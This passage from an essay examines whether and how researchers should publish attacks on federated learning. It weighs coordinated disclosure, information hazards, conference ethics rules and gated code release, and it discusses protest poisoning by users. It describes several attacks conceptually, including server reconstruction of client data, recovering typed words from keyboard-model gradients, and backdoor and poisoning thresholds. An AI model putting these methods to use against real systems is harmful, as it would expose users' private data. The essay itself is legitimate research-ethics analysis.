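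The noise also fails to protect a client when most of the others are fake. If 100 clients each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of √100 = 10. If 99 of the clients are fake and add none, it is only 1. In tests, the server could still reconstruct recognisable images and original sentences. Such an attack requires control of many fake devices, but Boenisch and colleagues point out that Google researchers had already used 189 in training the Gboard keyboard for a research project.

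They trace the weakness to an imbalance of power between server and users. If the software lets them, users who distrust the server can add enough noise to protect themselves or refuse to take part. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025), which presents another attack by a malicious server, also describes noise added by each client as the only robust defence its authors knew of.

An operator may nevertheless want to limit its own power. An honest company can have dishonest employees, and Boenisch and colleagues suggest that two or three people might be enough to approve a malicious change to its code. The company is then a defender, and a published attack gives it a reason to tighten its controls. It may also want to prove its honesty to users. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Google researchers, acknowledged that outsiders had few ways to check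 what a server did and that protection against fake clients was still an open problem.

By September 2026 Google had built a system that addresses much of this, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026). Phones encrypt their training data before uploading it, and only programs on a published list can obtain the keys. The programs run in trusted execution environments, which use special hardware to hide data from the server's operator and prove which code is running. Outside experts can inspect the programs and check that they apply differential privacy. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, an English keyboard model trained this way matched the existing one on the main measures of typing, and the limit on what it could reveal about any one person was three times as strict.

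Google's system shows that an operator can install a fix that protects users from the operator itself, but users now depend on the hardware, which has known security limitations. Their training data also leave the phone in encrypted form, although federated learning was originally meant to keep the data there. A dishonest operator has no reason to adopt such a system unless its clients insist.

Hospitals and banks are better placed than phone owners to insist on protections. *Separation of Powers in Federated Learning* (Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues, 2021) presents a system for such institutions that divides the server's work so that no single aggregator holds all the information. A hospital could make such a system a condition of joining, while a phone owner can usually only opt out.

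Whether publishing an attack does more good than harm depends on what the researcher publishes. Working code for a malicious server mainly helps an operator attack clients that cannot defend themselves. A clear warning is more useful to those clients than the code, because refusing to take part may be their only protection.

### "Someone else will publish it"

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that withholding an attack is futile because another group will soon publish it. They think a researcher should ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

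Suppose ten groups have found the same attack. Each can truthfully say that its silence would change nothing, because nine others might publish. But if all ten publish for that reason, attackers get a method they would otherwise have had to find themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore count the chance that attackers will discover an attack independently, but not the chance that other researchers will publish it. By the same reasoning, they advise authors to consider a whole line of research and what it is likely to lead to, rather than excuse a paper because it adds little to earlier ones.

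Hagendorff gives two more replies. The first is that discoveries are not inevitable, so we can say only that others might publish. The second is that restraint may spread by example. His evidence for this includes studies of solar panels and sustainable diets, but these differ from academic publishing, where the first group to announce a result usually gets the credit.

Some researchers may ignore a rule meant for the whole field. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) instead considers a single company's decision in a model of whether companies should release powerful AI models, and counts competitors' releases among the ways attackers can get what that company withholds. Both approaches are reasonable, but they suit different decisions. A conference deciding what to ask of its authors should consider the general rule, while an author who knows that another group has already submitted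 the same attack will achieve very little by withholding it. Hagendorff recognises that even a conference has limited control, because researchers can post papers online without review.

### Forbidden knowledge and information hazards

Hagendorff uses "forbidden knowledge" to mean knowledge that people consider too dangerous to produce or share. He offers five criteria for recognising it in machine learning: how much harm it could do, how soon, how easily people could get it, how much skill they would need to use it, and whether anyone would foresee or notice the misuse. His possible examples include massive vulnerabilities in machine-learning methods themselves, a category that could cover a serious attack on federated learning.

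He also ranks the forms in which researchers can share their work, from an idea to pseudocode, a detailed paper, source code, and finally a finished product. Each step lowers the skill needed to misuse the work. The researchers who built Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, published pseudocode but withheld the full program to protect the poker community and online poker companies.

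Hagendorff's strictest advice concerns problems with no fix. Computer security researchers delay publication until a patch is ready, but some dangers from machine learning may never have one. In certain areas, he thinks researchers should then not publish the work, or even do it. In federated learning, this advice would weigh heavily against publishing an attack by a malicious server when the only defence ruins the model. However, none of his five criteria measures how much publication would help defenders, so an attack that shows a promise of privacy to be false could score as badly as one that helps only criminals.

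In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) described a more general kind of risk, the information hazard, which arises when spreading true information may cause harm or help someone cause it. The danger can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or in a general idea that a capable person could develop alone. Attack code is closer to specific data, while the observation that a server could isolate one client by surrounding it with fake ones is closer to a general idea.

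Bostrom adds that merely drawing attention to information can be dangerous, even if it is already public. An attacker has many methods available and may not know which are worth trying. A survey that ranked twenty published attacks on federated learning would save him the work of finding out, without revealing anything new. Bostrom's point weakens the common defence that a paper only builds on public knowledge. However, a hospital deciding which attack to guard against first would want the same ranking.

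Bostrom does not estimate how common or serious such hazards are. He thinks it is often best to do nothing about them, because ignorance has dangers of its own. Attempts at suppression can also backfire, as when the British government tried to ban the memoir *Spycatcher* and helped make it a bestseller.

### What silence costs

Secrecy also keeps defenders ignorant, and it may delay them longer than it delays attackers. In Commey's model, each group eventually finds a substitute for whatever a company withholds. If a group finds one at a constant rate of λ per year, the probability that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so after one year the attackers have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and the defenders have a 50% chance. If the capability is equally useful to both groups, releasing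 it helps defenders more.

Commey does not conclude that companies should always release their models. Unskilled attackers, who would probably never have found a substitute, gain almost the full benefit of a release, and some harms are irreversible. The rates are also assumptions, and they concern AI models, not attack papers. Still, the pattern seems plausible when a server reconstructs its clients' data. A large operator employs people who could work out how to read its clients' updates, while a small hospital may never learn that this is possible unless someone publishes it. Secrecy then protects the stronger party. Bostrom, too, thinks outsiders have good reason to be sceptical when insiders say their dealings must stay secret.

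Restraint also has no obvious end date. Researchers who find a software flaw can wait for the patch before publishing. OpenAI planned to revisit its policy six months after announcing GPT-2, and released the full model three months after that. There is no comparable date for a weakness in how federated learning combines updates. In 2021, Boenisch and colleagues described how a malicious server could read clients' data, and Google's paper on verifiable training for Gboard came out in 2026. If Boenisch and colleagues had waited for a system like that, clients would have gone five years without the warning, and those in other federations might still be waiting.

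Supporters of restraint can answer that an author who withholds a paper can still publish it later, but can't recall it once it is published. This is a good reason to wait when the decision is close and someone is developing a defence, which they can do only if the author has told them about the attack.

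## The case for publishing under conditions

An author with a new attack can warn the people who might build a defence before telling everyone else. Security researchers have long done this with software flaws, and some of their conferences now expect it. This practice led to the view that authors should normally publish an attack, but only after warning whoever can act on the warning and considering who might get hurt. They may also need to withhold some details for a time. Researchers developed these conditions mostly for flaws in products, and some of the conditions fit federated learning badly.

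### Coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the party able to fix it, usually the company that makes the product. The two agree on a date for going public, by which time the company should have a repair ready, and the announcement then explains both the flaw and the remedy. ("Responsible disclosure", the phrase OpenAI borrowed for GPT-2, is an older name for the same practice.)

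Defenders need the head start because they have many other duties, while attackers have good reason to study a new flaw immediately. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers used more than half of widely exploited flaws less than a day after disclosure.

USENIX, which runs one of the four leading security conferences, explained the reasoning for coordinated disclosure in its 2025 ethics guidelines. If researchers go public first, attackers can use the flaw before it is fixed. If researchers stay silent, attackers may find it anyway, and nobody will have started on a repair. USENIX therefore expected researchers to tell the responsible party as soon as they discovered a flaw, and warned that it might reject their paper if they had told nobody and had no convincing reason for waiting. Coordinated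 disclosure thus limits how long a flaw can be kept secret as well as how soon it can be published, and the agreed date puts pressure on a company that would rather ignore the report.

### A flaw with no vendor

Suppose an open-source package for running federations does not check the length of incoming updates, so a malicious client can crash the server by sending one that is too long. The researcher who finds this bug can email the package's maintainers. They add the missing check, release a new version, and announce which older versions have the bug, so that every operator can tell whether to upgrade. The process might take a few weeks, and the repair does not make anyone's model less accurate.

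The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues lets one client recover other clients' sentences using only the models that clients receive in normal training. It does not depend on a bug, so a maintainer who received a report could fairly reply that the software works as intended. There is also no vendor to notify, because nobody owns the training method. Arguably, though, the researcher should notify every operator who trains a model this way, since each is responsible for its own settings.

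Privately warning every federation is hard because a researcher has no list of them to write to. News shared that widely also wouldn't stay secret for long. If the researcher told 50 organisations and each had an independent 2% chance of leaking the news, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Some of the people who need the warning are also the people most able to carry out the attack. In a federation of ten hospitals, the danger is a dishonest member, and the members have to agree on a defence. When an attack lets the server reconstruct its clients' data, a private report to the operator may give a dishonest operator the method months before the clients hear of it. Coordinated disclosure assumes that the vendor wants to fix the flaw, which may be false if the operator is malicious.

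For flaws that are widespread or that many organisations must fix, USENIX suggests going through a coordinator such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Lent and colleagues describe a similar role for computer emergency response teams and trusted communities of defenders, which can receive a report when there is no obvious company to approach. A coordinator has contacts that a doctoral student lacks, but it cannot distribute a patch for the client attack because none exists. The remedy is to add noise, which reduces accuracy, and each federation has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

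The maintainers of federated-learning packages may still be the most useful people to tell. They cannot repair averaging, but they can add a warning to the documentation and change the default settings so that a new federation adds noise unless its operator turns it off. One popular package may serve many federations, so a few emails could do a lot of good. Telling maintainers first is a modest form of coordinated disclosure, and it would delay the paper by weeks at most. None of the four ethics statements discussed earlier mentions doing this.

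### The Menlo Report and two kinds of moral reasoning

Deciding whom to tell does not settle whether to publish. For that, security researchers often turn to a set of principles adapted from medical ethics. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012), in *The Menlo Report*, which the US Department of Homeland Security funded, took three principles from a 1979 report on experiments with human subjects and added a fourth:

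- Respect for persons: people take part in research voluntarily and with informed consent, and researchers also respect those whom the work affects without studying them.
- Beneficence: researchers avoid doing harm, and try to make the probable benefits as large and the probable harms as small as they can.
- Justice: the benefits and burdens of research fall fairly on different people.
- Respect for law and public interest: researchers check what the law requires, are open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do.

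Openness about methods is a reason to publish an attack on federated learning in full. Justice is a reason to ask who will be at risk until systems are protected, since a large technology company can change its settings quickly and a consortium of small clinics may not have anyone who can. Respect for persons also applies to patients who have never heard of the paper.

Before applying the principles, researchers are supposed to list everyone with a stake in the work. *The Menlo Report* includes malicious actors in that list because disclosing the details of a vulnerability can provide "a blueprint for widespread and wide-ranging harm". Researchers have to think about what attackers will do with the results, though they do not owe attackers any benefit.

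The principles can point to different decisions. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno et al., 2023), which USENIX recommends to authors, examines invented dilemmas through two schools of moral philosophy. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, so they weigh expected benefits against expected harms. Deontologists think people have rights and duties that a better overall result cannot override. USENIX connects beneficence with consequentialism and respect for persons with deontology.

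One of the dilemmas, as Lent and colleagues summarise it, concerns a medical implant that has a security flaw and whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Researchers who reveal the flaw respect patients' right to informed consent and to control over their own bodies, while those who keep quiet spare patients fear about something nobody can repair. Kohno and colleagues show that each decision has a serious philosophical defence.

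As with the implant, there is no vendor to notify about a weakness in federated learning. But an affected hospital can add noise or leave the federation, while a patient cannot easily do without an implant, so the case for telling people is stronger in federated learning.

### One attack, reasoned both ways

The client attack by Shrikanth and colleagues shows where the two kinds of reasoning agree and where they differ. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a table of the people whom security research commonly affects. For this attack, the table would include federation operators, the maintainers of their software, and the Enron employees whose emails the paper prints. Less directly, the attack affects people whose words train live models, researchers who will reuse the code, and dishonest clients who might misuse it.

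A consequentialist would estimate what each possible decision leads to. Suppose that without publication, dishonest clients somewhere would discover the attack and carry it out once a year, and that publication raises this to four times a year while every federation is exposed. A private warning reaches half the operators, who are all protected after six months. Publication reaches everyone, and operators who respond to it take a year. With these invented figures, the number of attacks over five years would be:

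| Decision | Every operator who hears responds | Only the half that a private warning can reach ever respond |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 5 | 5 |
| Immediate publication | 4 | 12 |
| Private warning, then publication after six months | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Private warning only | 2.75 | 2.75 |

Immediate publication leads to four attacks in the first year. If every operator has responded by then, there are no more. If half never respond, there are two attacks a year for another four years, bringing the total to 12. With a private warning first, there is an average of half an attack during the six months before publication. If everyone responds, there are two more in the following year, while the remaining operators catch up.

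In both columns, a private warning before publication is better than immediate publication. Whether publication should follow the warning depends on how many operators respond. If they all do, publishing is slightly better than not publishing, but if half never do, it is much worse. The calculation leaves out two benefits of publishing that a consequentialist would also have to estimate: someone might invent a less burdensome defence than noise, and clients might leave an unsafe federation.

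Someone who reasons from rights would ask who could fairly complain about each decision. Suppose a patient agreed to let a hospital train a model on her notes because she believed nobody outside the hospital could read them. If another member of the federation can read them, her consent rests on a mistake. Researchers who know this and tell only the operators leave her mistaken, even if they also make an attack less likely. The private warning that did well in the table is hard to defend on this view, unless the operators pass it on to patients.

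The same patient could also complain if the researchers gave people who wanted to read her notes a working tool before her hospital had time to respond. The person who used the tool would wrong her more seriously, but the researchers could foresee that they were helping. Telling her that future patients will be safer would be a poor answer. Her two complaints are compatible, because she needs to know about the risk but does not need the code to be public. Rights-based reasoning thus supports warning the public early, naming the risky settings and the available defence, and withholding the code for a time.

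The paper also prints Enron emails, which raise a separate issue. A consequentialist would expect reprinting public emails to do little extra harm, while someone who reasons from rights would object that the people named never agreed to it. Both would still advise blacking out the identifying details, since even a small harm needs some benefit to justify it.

When the two kinds of reasoning disagree, USENIX asks authors to explain which one they followed and why, and to justify their assumptions about how likely different outcomes are. It also warns against deciding first and then finding an ethical argument for the decision. For this attack, the assumption about how many operators will respond most needs justifying.

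### What conferences require

Conferences cannot stop anyone from posting a paper online, but they decide which papers earn academic credit, so authors have a strong motive to follow their rules. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) reports that USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in its call for papers in 2013, in a single sentence. The other leading conferences followed by 2017.

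Interest grew after 2021, when another of those conferences, IEEE S&P, accepted a paper by University of Minnesota researchers who had deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux operating system. Developers objected that they had been experimented on without their consent, and the researchers withdrew the paper. Most attacks on federated learning raise few such questions about how a study is conducted, because they run in simulation on public data. The main ethical decision is whether and how to publish them, and a rule written mainly to protect experimental subjects may not help much with that.

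USENIX Security has changed its ethics rules every year since 2025:

- For 2025 it became the first of the four leading conferences to make every paper discuss ethics. Its guidelines told researchers and reviewers to accept that the most ethical course is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it afterwards.
- For 2026, in USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2025), it asked for a stakeholder analysis in a separate appendix, or a justified alternative. Authors had to cover the effects of publication as well as those of the research, describe the harms they had not managed to reduce, and explain why they had decided to publish.
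- For 2027, in USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), it made the appendix optional but strongly encouraged it. USENIX now expects most papers that use established approaches to need little ethical analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to concentrate on new or substantial risks. Reviewers still assess ethics and may reject a paper on those grounds.

The latest version saves effort on papers that endanger nobody. But an attack on federated learning can use a well-established approach and still create substantial risk, for instance by making an old reconstruction method work on much larger groups of clients. Researchers may honestly think that such a paper is routine.

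USENIX also wants authors to share their code and data so that others can check the results. For 2026 it required them to do so at submission, and made acceptance depend on public availability. It allowed authors to withhold material for stated reasons, such as preventing people from misusing an attack before defences are deployed. Confusingly, on a shorter page for authors, *Ethics and open science policy*, USENIX threatens immediate rejection for anyone who does not share their material publicly and permanently, and mentions no exceptions. An author who read only that page would think that a paper with withheld attack code could not be accepted.

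The 2026 exception suits a product with a vendor, because the patch has a release date. When the weakness is in averaging, one federation may add noise this month while another never does, so it is unclear when defences count as deployed. For 2027, USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason for withholding code and does not mention deployment. This wording fits federated learning better, but it leaves unclear when authors should release the code. USENIX also asks authors to show reviewers the withheld code in confidence if they can, so that someone outside the team can check it.

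Together, the 2027 rules make releasing an attack easier than withholding it. Authors who keep their code private have to explain why in a compulsory appendix, while those who release it need not write anything about possible harm unless a reviewer asks. This is a reasonable default for most security research, where open code rarely hurts anyone. For attacks with no known defense, a conference could ask authors to give a reason whether they release the code or withhold it.

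Machine-learning conferences, which publish many attacks on federated learning, have their own rules. NeurIPS, one of the largest, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist on reproducibility, ethics and societal impact. Its advice on reducing harm includes giving access only to approved users (gated release) and supplying defences along with attacks, but a paper can be accepted without following either suggestion.

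For federated learning, one advantage of NeurIPS's advice over USENIX's is that authors can supply a defence without finding a vendor. But requiring a defence would be a mistake. Authors who found a weakness with no known remedy could not publish even a warning, although that is when clients most need one. Some authors would also add a token defence they had barely tested. It would be better to ask authors to test existing defences and report which ones work, as Shrikanth and colleagues did.

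### Ways of releasing code

Authors who want others to test an attack can attach legal conditions to its release, and some have tried this. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that alters malicious Android apps so that malware detectors miss them. On VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 commercial scanners, the tool reduced the average share of scanners that detected an app from 27% to 13%. Scano and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could use the tool, and they released it publicly with disclaimers, guidelines for responsible use, and a licence that prohibits unethical or harmful use.

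A licence will not stop someone who already spreads malware. It might have slightly more effect in federated learning, where the attacker could be an employee of a bank or an analytics firm with lawyers and auditors. That employee may hesitate to install software whose terms forbid what they plan to do. But a vague licence can also deter honest users, since a hospital's lawyers may be unsure what counts as unethical and decide it is safer to refuse.

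*DroidBreaker* also shows a benefit of sharing code. When Scano and colleagues ran the original code of an earlier attack, it rebuilt only 4 of 100 apps against one detector and none against another. They traced the problem to a programming fault, and the attack succeeded once they fixed it. The fault might have gone unnoticed if the earlier team had kept its code private.

Gated release keeps the code available to defenders, but it makes work for both the applicants and the people who review them. *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) tested a new aggregation rule against seven existing attacks. If each attack had required a separate application, the researchers would have needed seven approvals before starting. A conference or university could reduce this work by keeping many attacks in one repository and approving each researcher once. Whoever ran the repository would still have to decide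 who counts as a defender. For example, a consortium of hospitals and the company that runs its server might both apply, even though the hospitals might need protection from that company.

Authors can also release a test instead of the attack. Lent and colleagues praise a study that planted invented private records, known as canaries, in its training data so that the attack could recover those instead of real people's secrets. In a similar tool for federations, the operator would plant invented sentences, and the tool would report how many a dishonest client could recover but would not display any text. A hospital consortium could then learn most of what it needs to know about its own settings. A skilled programmer could change the tool to print real sentences, so it would mainly keep the attack from people who can run software but not modify it.

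Delay is the simplest condition to apply. USENIX let researchers with papers accepted for 2026 request an embargo until the conference opened on 12 August. This gave the first group, whose final versions were due on 15 January, almost seven months to issue private warnings without losing their place at the conference. Because the embargo has a fixed end, publication does not have to wait until every federation has installed a defence.

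### What authors do in practice

Before USENIX made ethics sections compulsory, most security papers had none. In *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) found no discussion of ethics in 839 (73%) of all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024. Two people independently coded each of the first 460 papers, and one person coded each of the rest, with spot checks.

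That figure probably makes security researchers look more careless than they are. Most of the 839 papers offered theory, proofs, better system designs or ways of detecting vulnerabilities, rather than reporting a specific vulnerability or a study of people. But 257 papers mentioned disclosing a vulnerability, while only 159 discussed balancing risks against benefits. Researchers in this field are more used to reporting whom they told than to explaining why publication does more good than harm. That explanation matters more for an attack on averaging, because there may be nobody obvious to tell.

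*The Menlo Report*, the framework that many of them might use for such an explanation, is also losing its official support. Only 36 of the papers named it, and Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that the Department of Homeland Security has archived it without a replacement. They interviewed 24 researchers and found no commonly accepted standard, with many relying on instinct and experience.

Lent and colleagues studied attacks on language models and defences against them, a field closer to federated learning. They used keywords such as "backdoor" and "inversion" to select 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024. Of these, 41 did not discuss ethics, and 37% mentioned possible misuse. None reported using coordinated disclosure. Many justified their work as a way to raise awareness of security flaws, yet 36% had no usable public code.

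The lack of a vendor explains only part of this. Some researchers attacked small models they trained themselves, so they had nobody to notify. Others attacked models from Google, Meta or OpenAI, and could have contacted those companies. Some may have done so without mentioning it in their papers, which were all the coders had to go on. Even so, coordinated disclosure clearly had not become a habit in this field, and researchers who attack federated learning often come from the same machine-learning background.

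Compulsory ethics sections might change such habits, or they might only produce more text. Hantke and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, ten of them senior. More than half said writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their work, but two junior researchers said they had copied wording from other papers or used a language model to write the section. A senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse passwords or choose weaker ones.

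USENIX enforced its new rule strictly at first. According to Hantke and colleagues, the rule led to the rejection of more than 20% of papers in the first round of submissions for 2025, mainly because the ethics section was missing. A former programme chair said that almost everyone they had talked to hated the requirement. The interviews cannot show how common box-ticking is. It may be more common than these 20 interviewees suggest, because people who volunteer for an interview about ethics probably care about it more than average.

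A complete ethics section can still contain a bad argument. In their statement, El Mestari and colleagues follow much the same steps as USENIX asked for in 2026, but they wrongly argue that running an attack only in simulation makes the code safe. A reviewer who checks only that each part of the analysis is present would miss this mistake.

Conference rules also come late, because reviewers see a paper only when the research is over. By then the authors may have posted it online with the code, which USENIX allows during review. One interviewee had seen a leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another conference accept it. Some junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they would like to consult an ethics committee while still planning a study. Two senior interviewees recalled a service that offered this, but it closed because few researchers used it.

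## The objection that attackers are not always in the wrong

Some researchers argue that a federated learning system may harm the people whose data it uses, and that someone who attacks it may be protecting them. They therefore reject the assumption that attackers do harm, defenders prevent it, and a paper is worth publishing if it helps defenders more. People who argue for publication, restraint or conditions mostly share this assumption, though they disagree about how much an attack paper helps each side.

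### What researchers assume

Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, looked for this starting point in papers from NeurIPS 2020, which required a broader impact statement, an early kind of ethics statement. They searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for strings such as "robust", "poison" and "attack", then checked the 154 matches by hand and kept the 91 that dealt with attempts to interfere with a model. Of these, 88 included a statement.

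The four researchers first read most of the conference's 16 spotlight papers and based their questions on the themes they noticed. All four coded the spotlights, two coded each of the other papers, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They recorded whether a statement mentioned negative effects, limitations, uses of the work or the ethics of doing the research, whether it cited other work, and who funded the paper.

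Most of the 88 statements were thin, with 58 mainly restating their papers' conclusions or plans for future work. Only 45 mentioned any negative effect, most often a security risk such as misuse of a published attack, and only five discussed the ethics of conducting the research. Military funders had supported 32 of the 91 papers.

Albert and colleagues also looked for two assumptions. The first is that machine-learning systems should resist attack, whatever people use them for. The researchers found this assumption in 62 statements and its rejection in 11, and could not tell in the other 15. The second is that attackers are bad and defenders are good. The researchers found this in 38 statements, its rejection in eight, and no clear position in the other 42.

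The evidence for the first assumption is stronger. In the abstract, the researchers write that most authors hold both, but 38 of 88 is 43%. It is 83% of the 46 that took a position, but the others may think differently. The researchers also infer authors' values from short texts required by a conference. An author who calls robustness a benefit may never have thought about a police state using the model, though Albert and colleagues could fairly reply that this is what worries them.

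The study covered some work on federated learning, including a backdoor paper, but excluded attacks on the privacy of training data, so it provides no direct evidence about gradient inversion. The objection applies better to poisoning in any case, because a defence against poisoning strengthens whoever runs the server, while a defence against gradient inversion protects the clients.

### The politics of defending a model

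A year earlier, Albert, Penney and colleagues had made the underlying argument in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), using facial recognition as their example. A facial-recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence against one also works against the other. Albert and colleagues asked "safe from whom?" when the US military's research agency announced a programme to make machine learning safe from deception.

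They describe three attacks that can serve good ends:

- Someone who suspects that a company trained on her photograph can test whether it was in the training data, which may help her bring a court case.
- A photographer can alter pictures of a demonstration so that software does not recognise the people in them.
- An investigator can extract information from a lender's model to check whether it relies on race.

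A stronger defence can make all of these harder, but it can also lead to more intrusive surveillance. In their scenario, protesters wear masks and the state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing designed to confuse the software, and the state installs a published defence against that. Finally, the state stops using face recognition and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. The scenario is speculative, as they acknowledge, but each technique in it already existed in some form.

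Albert, Penney and colleagues want companies that sell machine-learning systems to investigate how customers will use them, and to refuse to strengthen a system against people who are resisting abuse. They admit that voluntary rules of this kind have had limited success with commercial spyware. They do not ask researchers to stop working on defences.

### Clients who poison a model in protest

Suppose a delivery company trains a model on its drivers' phones to predict which of them are likely to join a union. Their data never leaves the phones, so the company can truthfully say it uses federated learning. But keeping the data on the phones does not limit what the company does with the finished model. Some drivers respond by sending false model updates. In a typical security paper, these drivers would be malicious clients and the company would be the victim.

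The number of drivers the protest needs depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose there are 100 drivers and each honest update is +1. With a plain average, one driver alone can reverse the training by sending −101. If the server caps updates at 2, the protest needs 34 drivers, since (66 × 1 − 34 × 2) / 100 = −0.02. If the server takes the median, the protest needs about half of them. A cap stops a lone saboteur but not a large, organised group, which may seem fair, but the company chooses the rule and can choose one that requires more support than the drivers can gather.

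Researchers have studied similar protests outside federated learning. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes how the public can pressure technology companies that depend on its data. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data. In data poisoning, they supply misleading data, for example by playing music they dislike to confuse a recommendation system. They can also give their data to a competitor. Vincent and colleagues think poisoning raises the most serious ethical and legal problems of the three, because it is deceptive and may be illegal. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) likewise concluded that poisoning could plausibly violate the main US law against hacking, though the researchers thought it was unsettled how that law applies to machine learning.

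Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, tested how differential privacy affects such campaigns. In one simulation, job applicants inserted an unusual character into their CVs every 20 words so that the model would associate it with a particular skill. The researchers measured what share of the data the group had to control before this worked almost every time. On all four datasets, which also included images and bank records, stricter privacy required a larger group, because differential privacy limits each person's influence on the model.

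A company could therefore use privacy as a pretext for weakening its users. Solanki and colleagues found no evidence that any company had done so to block this kind of campaign, and the strictest settings also made the company's own model less accurate. They trained their models on centralized data, but federations use the same combination of caps and noise, so the effect probably occurs there too.

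No published study appears to examine a data strike or protest poisoning in federated learning. The nearest work treats uncooperative clients as an incentive problem. *Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (2021) proposes payments that encourage self-interested clients to follow the protocol. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) shows that a client may distort its updates to make the model more accurate on its own data. The drivers, by contrast, don't want the model to work at all, so a small payment may not change their minds.

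### Attacks that test a promise of privacy

People can also use an attack to hold an operator to account. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) of Trinity College Dublin did this with Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning to suggest the next word. They extracted the model from the app, trained it on a public collection of text messages to produce the kind of update a phone would send, and then tried to recover the messages from the update.

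Finding the words was easy. The model gives every word in its dictionary a probability of coming next, and each word has its own bias. For one prediction, the gradient for that bias is the word's probability, minus 1 if the user typed the word. A typed word with a probability of 0.01 therefore has a gradient of −0.99, while an untyped word with a probability of 0.002 has a gradient of +0.002. Over a whole message, the summed gradients are usually negative for the typed words and positive for all the others, so the server only has to list the words with negative gradients.

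Suliman and Leith put the words in order by having the updated model build sentences from them and keeping the sentences that training had made much more probable. The attack on words worked well even when the phone trained on 256 sentences at once. Noise strong enough to stop it also ruined the model. Words missing from the 9,502-word dictionary, such as unusual names, remained hidden.

The attack shows what Google could learn from a single phone's update, but not that Google ever did this. The Google paper *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) explains that the service combines updates immediately and does not store individual ones or give anyone access to them. Google had also begun using differential privacy in February 2022, eight months before the Dublin paper, but that guarantee covered the finished model and not the updates arriving at the server,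 so users still had to trust Google's internal controls. Suliman and Leith argue that if users have to trust the server anyway, federated learning is redundant. That goes too far, since federated learning still reduces how much data the server receives, but users deserve to know that they are relying on trust.

This kind of attack is much easier to justify than poisoning. Suliman and Leith did not read any live user's messages or interfere with the keyboard. A hospital could likewise reconstruct its own records from its own update before deciding whether to join a federation. Publishing the attack's code also adds little risk, because an attacker needs individual updates, and the party most likely to have them is the operator whose promise is in question.

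### What counts as misuse

In the earlier arguments about publication, successful attacks counted as harm. If the objection is right, someone has to judge whose interests a system serves before deciding whether an attack on it is misuse. The drivers' success would then count as a benefit of publishing, and a defence that stopped them would count as a harm.

This also affects the conditions for publishing. Coordinated disclosure would warn the delivery company first and give it time to block the drivers. Gated release would probably favour the company too, since its security team looks more like a defender than an informal group of drivers does. Vincent and colleagues point out that the people best placed to poison data have strong technical skills and are already relatively privileged. Working code would make protest possible for people without those skills.

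Defences can also entrench a system that treats people badly. Gboard's servers check that updates come from genuine software, which keeps out networks of fake phones. The same check on the drivers' phones would block a modified app, although drivers could still feed false data to the real one.

Some defences exclude people who are not protesting. In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues gave one client pictures of Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks, and gave an honest client 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. The server used a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. This rule rejected the attacker but also rejected the honest client for being too different, and the model performed badly on WOW planes. Without the rule, the model learned to recognise WOW planes but also learned the backdoor. *A Survey on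 Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) warns that such rules may exclude members of minority groups, whose data are often statistically rare.

### Replies to the objection

A published method works for anyone who can run it. The drivers' technique would work just as well for a rival company that wanted to ruin a useful safety model. *FedThief* (2025) describes clients who damage the shared model while keeping an accurate version for themselves, which is clearly not a protest. An author who publishes a general poisoning attack cannot know whether more drivers or more rivals will use it. A possible good use is therefore a weak reason to release code unless the author can say who is likely to use it and against what.

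Poisoning also affects other participants, who never agreed to it. If the drivers' model also warned them when they were about to fall asleep, the protest could endanger their colleagues. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoned data changed the recommended dose by 359% for a tenth of patients. Even a justified complaint against a hospital would not excuse doing that to patients. *POTs* (2018), which proposes tools for resisting harmful systems from outside, accepts that sabotage can create new harms.

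Robustness protects weak parties as well as powerful ones, because a system left open to protesters is also open to attackers who would harm small groups. One backdoor built by Wang and colleagues made a model mislabel people in traditional Cretan costume. They warn that such failures can affect small groups most, since their data are too rare for ordinary tests to reveal the problem. *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) found that an attacker with only a few clients could make a model much less accurate for some groups than for others.

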